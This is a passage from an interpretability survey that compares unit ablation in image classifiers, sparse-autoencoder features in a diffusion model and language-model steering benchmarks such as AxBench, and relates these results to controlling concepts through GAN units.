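Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by measuring how removing a unit affected accuracy in each category as well as overall. One unit in their AlexNet, which sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. Even a loss of 23 percentage points in one of 365 categories lowers the average by just 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing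 the unit lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one category.

Zhou and colleagues also reproduced the earlier finding. The more selective a unit was, the less it affected overall accuracy, but the more it affected the category that suffered most. They found that a higher IoU from Network Dissection also predicted more damage to the worst-hit category, though less strongly than class selectivity did. They inferred that units matching a concept contribute to many categories.

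The worst-hit category is whichever of the 365 loses the most accuracy, so the test shows that matched units tend to matter for something, but not that they matter for the concept they match. The examples do suggest a link to the matched concept, since switching off a unit for waterfalls hurt the recognition of waterfalls, fountains and hot springs, and the waterfall category lost 50% of its accuracy. But *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) noted that the category that loses the most accuracy is not always the one the unit responds to most strongly.

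### The ski resort experiment

Bau and colleagues revisited the question in 2020 with VGG-16, another classifier of places. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by their individual effect on each category. For ski resorts, the top four were active on snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table gives the network's accuracy after they removed groups of units. The middle column measures how well the network tells ski resorts from other places. Guessing would give 50% in that column and 0.27% in the last.

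| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The classifier thus relied almost entirely on twenty units to recognise ski resorts. The other categories followed the same pattern. Removing each category's top 20 units lowered average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.6%.

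The experiment shows that a few units account for most of the effect on a category, and that the most important units for ski resorts match sensible concepts. The experiment does not show how often a matched unit has an effect, because the units were not ranked by IoU. The church experiment is more direct evidence on that question, since its tree units were chosen by IoU.

They did compare importance with matching across the whole layer. Units that were among the four most important for many categories had higher IoU scores, and units that were important for one category or none were harder to interpret. Morcos and colleagues, whose finding sounds like the opposite, measured class selectivity rather than how well a unit matches a concept. Suppose a unit matches trees perfectly, and trees are equally common in 183 of the 365 categories and absent from the rest. Its mean activity over the other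 categories is half its highest mean for any category, so its class selectivity is (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or 0.33. A unit can therefore match a concept very well without being selective for a category, and it may be useful because many categories share the concept.

In GAN experiments, the FID resembles a classifier's overall accuracy, and the pixel count for one object resembles its accuracy on one category. An unchanged FID is therefore poor evidence that a unit has no effect.

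### Training classifiers with fewer selective units

Leavitt and Morcos argued that ablating single units could not settle the dispute. Other units may carry the same information, which hides the effect. Ablation also tests a network that learned to work with the unit in place, so it cannot show whether the network needed to learn such a unit at all. They therefore changed what the classifier learns, by adding a term to the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

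classification error − α × mean selectivity

The extra term discourages selective units when α is negative and encourages them when α is positive. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, discouraging selectivity lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. When mean selectivity fell to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the extra term. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at the strongest setting. In a network for CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity about twentyfold lowered accuracy by about 2%.

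The penalty on selectivity might only have moved it from single units into mixtures of units, as a rotation would. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the mixture with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the training had reduced selectivity rather than just moving it.

In other results, selective units matter more. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites work by Amjad and colleagues in which removing several units together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial, although removing units one at a time had not. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning early in training. A trained classifier could therefore contain selective units that no longer matter much.

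None of this is evidence that the tree units in the church generator don't control its trees. They could do so even if another GAN might learn to draw equally good trees without any matched unit. Repeating the experiment on a GAN would require penalising matching during training and checking whether the images got worse.

### Learned features in a diffusion model

Recent studies often analyze the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of units. An SAE is a small extra network that learns to express a layer's values as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. Each pattern is a feature, which researchers can label, strengthen or weaken much as they would a unit.

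In symbols, h ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …, where h holds the values of all units at one place, each f is a feature and most of the amounts s are zero. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps the k largest amounts and sets the others to zero, which is a common way to enforce this.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to SDXL Turbo, a fast diffusion model that generates an image from a written prompt. They ran it on 1.5 million prompts and trained an SAE with 5,120 features for each of four blocks of layers. As in a GAN, every feature has its own featuremap, here with 16×16 cells. To switch a feature on in part of an image, they add a multiple of its pattern to the values in the chosen cells. To switch it off, they subtract a multiple of the pattern.

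Their test starts from two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same phrase with "bunny" in place of "pig". The model draws both from the same random noise. A segmentation model marks the two animals, and the program selects features that are active inside the marked regions. The bunny is then drawn again with some of its features subtracted and some of the pig's added.

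Surkov and colleagues inspected the images by hand and kept 296 pairs in nine kinds of edit, from adding an object to changing the style. They measured how much each edited image differed from the original, and used CLIP, a network that compares images with text, to measure how well it fitted the other prompt. They found that SAE features gave finer control over the transfer than either the model's own neurons or copying all the values inside the region. One block was most effective for adding, deleting and changing objects, and another for colour, background and style.

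Selecting features by their activity inside a segmented region resembles dissection. The scoring is better than in the GAN experiments, because the segmentation model that selects the features does not also score the result. But the program can move many features together, 160 in one setting, so the result applies to the group and doesn't show whether the best-matched features contributed most. The test is also easier than ordinary editing, because it leaves out pairs with faulty images or masks.

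### Detection and steering in language models

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, makes a more direct comparison by scoring every method on both detection and steering for each concept. Detection measures how well a method can tell texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. Steering measures whether changing the model's internal values makes it write about the concept.

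The tests covered two layers in each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Another language model wrote the texts that contain each concept. Some of the texts without the concept were deliberately hard to classify because they used a related word in a different sense. The detection score is the chance that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

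To steer the model, the program adds a multiple of a chosen pattern to the layer's values while the model answers an instruction. It tries 14 strengths, chooses the one that works best on half of the instructions and tests it on the other half. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which are including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. The table shows averages over the four layers.

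| Method | Source of the pattern | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Average with the concept minus average without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Classifier fitted to the layer's values | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE, chosen by detection | Feature that best detects the concept in example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
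| SAE, chosen by label | Feature whose automatic label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe was almost the best at detecting concepts but one of the worst at steering. A probe can use any value that accompanies the concept, including values that the later layers ignore, like the idle unit A in the toy generator.

The two SAE rows are the closest test of whether a higher IoU means more control, because they differ only in how Wu and colleagues chose the feature. Choosing by detection raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Both steering scores are so low, though, that a difference would be hard to see. ReFT-r1 was good at detection and much better than either SAE method at steering, so one pattern can do both when it is trained for both. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on steering, higher than any method in the table.

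### Features that respond and features that act

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation for the weak steering. They pass a feature's pattern through the model's output step and list the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) it most favours. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are also on this list. To get the output score, they strengthen the feature while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the model becomes to produce a token from the list.

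They scored 100 random features from each layer of the two Gemma models. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, features mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Strengthening it moderately had no relevant effect, and strengthening it further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair", and strengthening it made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

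Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger model, using only features with a high enough output score. The comparison includes LoRA, which adapts a model by training a small number of extra weights.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All SAE features, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
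| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench. The filter raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered run. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the rest of the gain, which was present before filtering. The filtered averages seem to cover only the concepts whose features passed, while the LoRA averages cover all of them, so the remaining gap to LoRA may be larger than it appears.

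Computing the output score involves a small intervention, so selecting features by this score resembles the causal search for GAN units more than it resembles dissection. The success of this selection method supports testing a feature's effect before relying on it.

Better labels may help too. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled SAE features using labelled examples, and came close to LoRA on AxBench. Even when they used only the interpretive parts of their procedure, the selected features were "surprisingly causal" of their labels. This is evidence against dismissing matching entirely, because AxBench had relied on automatic labels that often describe single words and miss broader ideas.

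The highest-ranked features may not form the best group for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) ranked features by several statistical scores and steered with the top k. Steering success did not keep improving as k grew. The paper then kept the top half of each group and drew the other half at random from features ranked somewhat lower. With k = 20, for example, this means keeping the top 10 and drawing 10 more from roughly the next 20. Some of these mixed groups steered better than the top k. Among many random groups, a few will do better by luck, so the winners would need a second test on new prompts. Still, the top 20 GAN units by IoU might not be the best 20 for controlling the image either.

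### Differences that matter for GAN units

The four kinds of experiment differ in what they match, what they change and who judges the result.

| Network | What researchers match | Intervention | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A unit and something in a photograph | Set the unit to zero | Category labels |
| Diffusion model | SAE features and a region of the image | Add and subtract patterns | Image and text comparison networks |
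| Language model | A pattern and a concept in a text | Add the pattern | A language model |
| GAN | A unit and a concept in the generated image | Force the unit to zero or a high value | Usually a segmentation model |

The classifier experiments remove units, so they are comparable to removing trees from churches, while AxBench only adds concepts, which is comparable to adding doors. Even if a pattern gets a low steering score, the model may still need it when writing about the concept on its own.

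The distinction between input and output scores applies only partly to GANs. A language model reads one word and produces the next, so a feature can respond to "primary" and make "school" more likely. A GAN generator receives no input image containing a tree for a unit to respond to, so matching should predict effects better in a GAN than in a language model. Matching can still fail in the ways seen in the toy generator, and those failures are possible in any of these networks.

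An SAE feature also differs from a unit. In SDXL Turbo, adding one feature can change all 1,280 values at a location, while forcing one GAN unit changes a single value in its layer. A single feature might therefore control a concept that no single unit controls, so the steering scores cannot be used to estimate how often GAN units control their matched concepts.

AxBench's scoring method would transfer more easily. Suppose an ablation scores 1.0 for removing trees, 0.9 for preserving the rest of the image and 0.2 for realism. The average is 0.7, but the harmonic mean, which AxBench uses, is only 0.42, so an ablation that ruined the picture would not count as a successful removal.

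One could also train an SAE on layer4 of the church generator. Each image supplies 64 locations, so six million images would provide as many examples as Surkov and colleagues used for each block. One could then compare the best tree feature with the best tree unit, by IoU and by how many tree pixels disappear when each is switched off. This would show whether the poor control of some objects comes from the generator or from switching single units.
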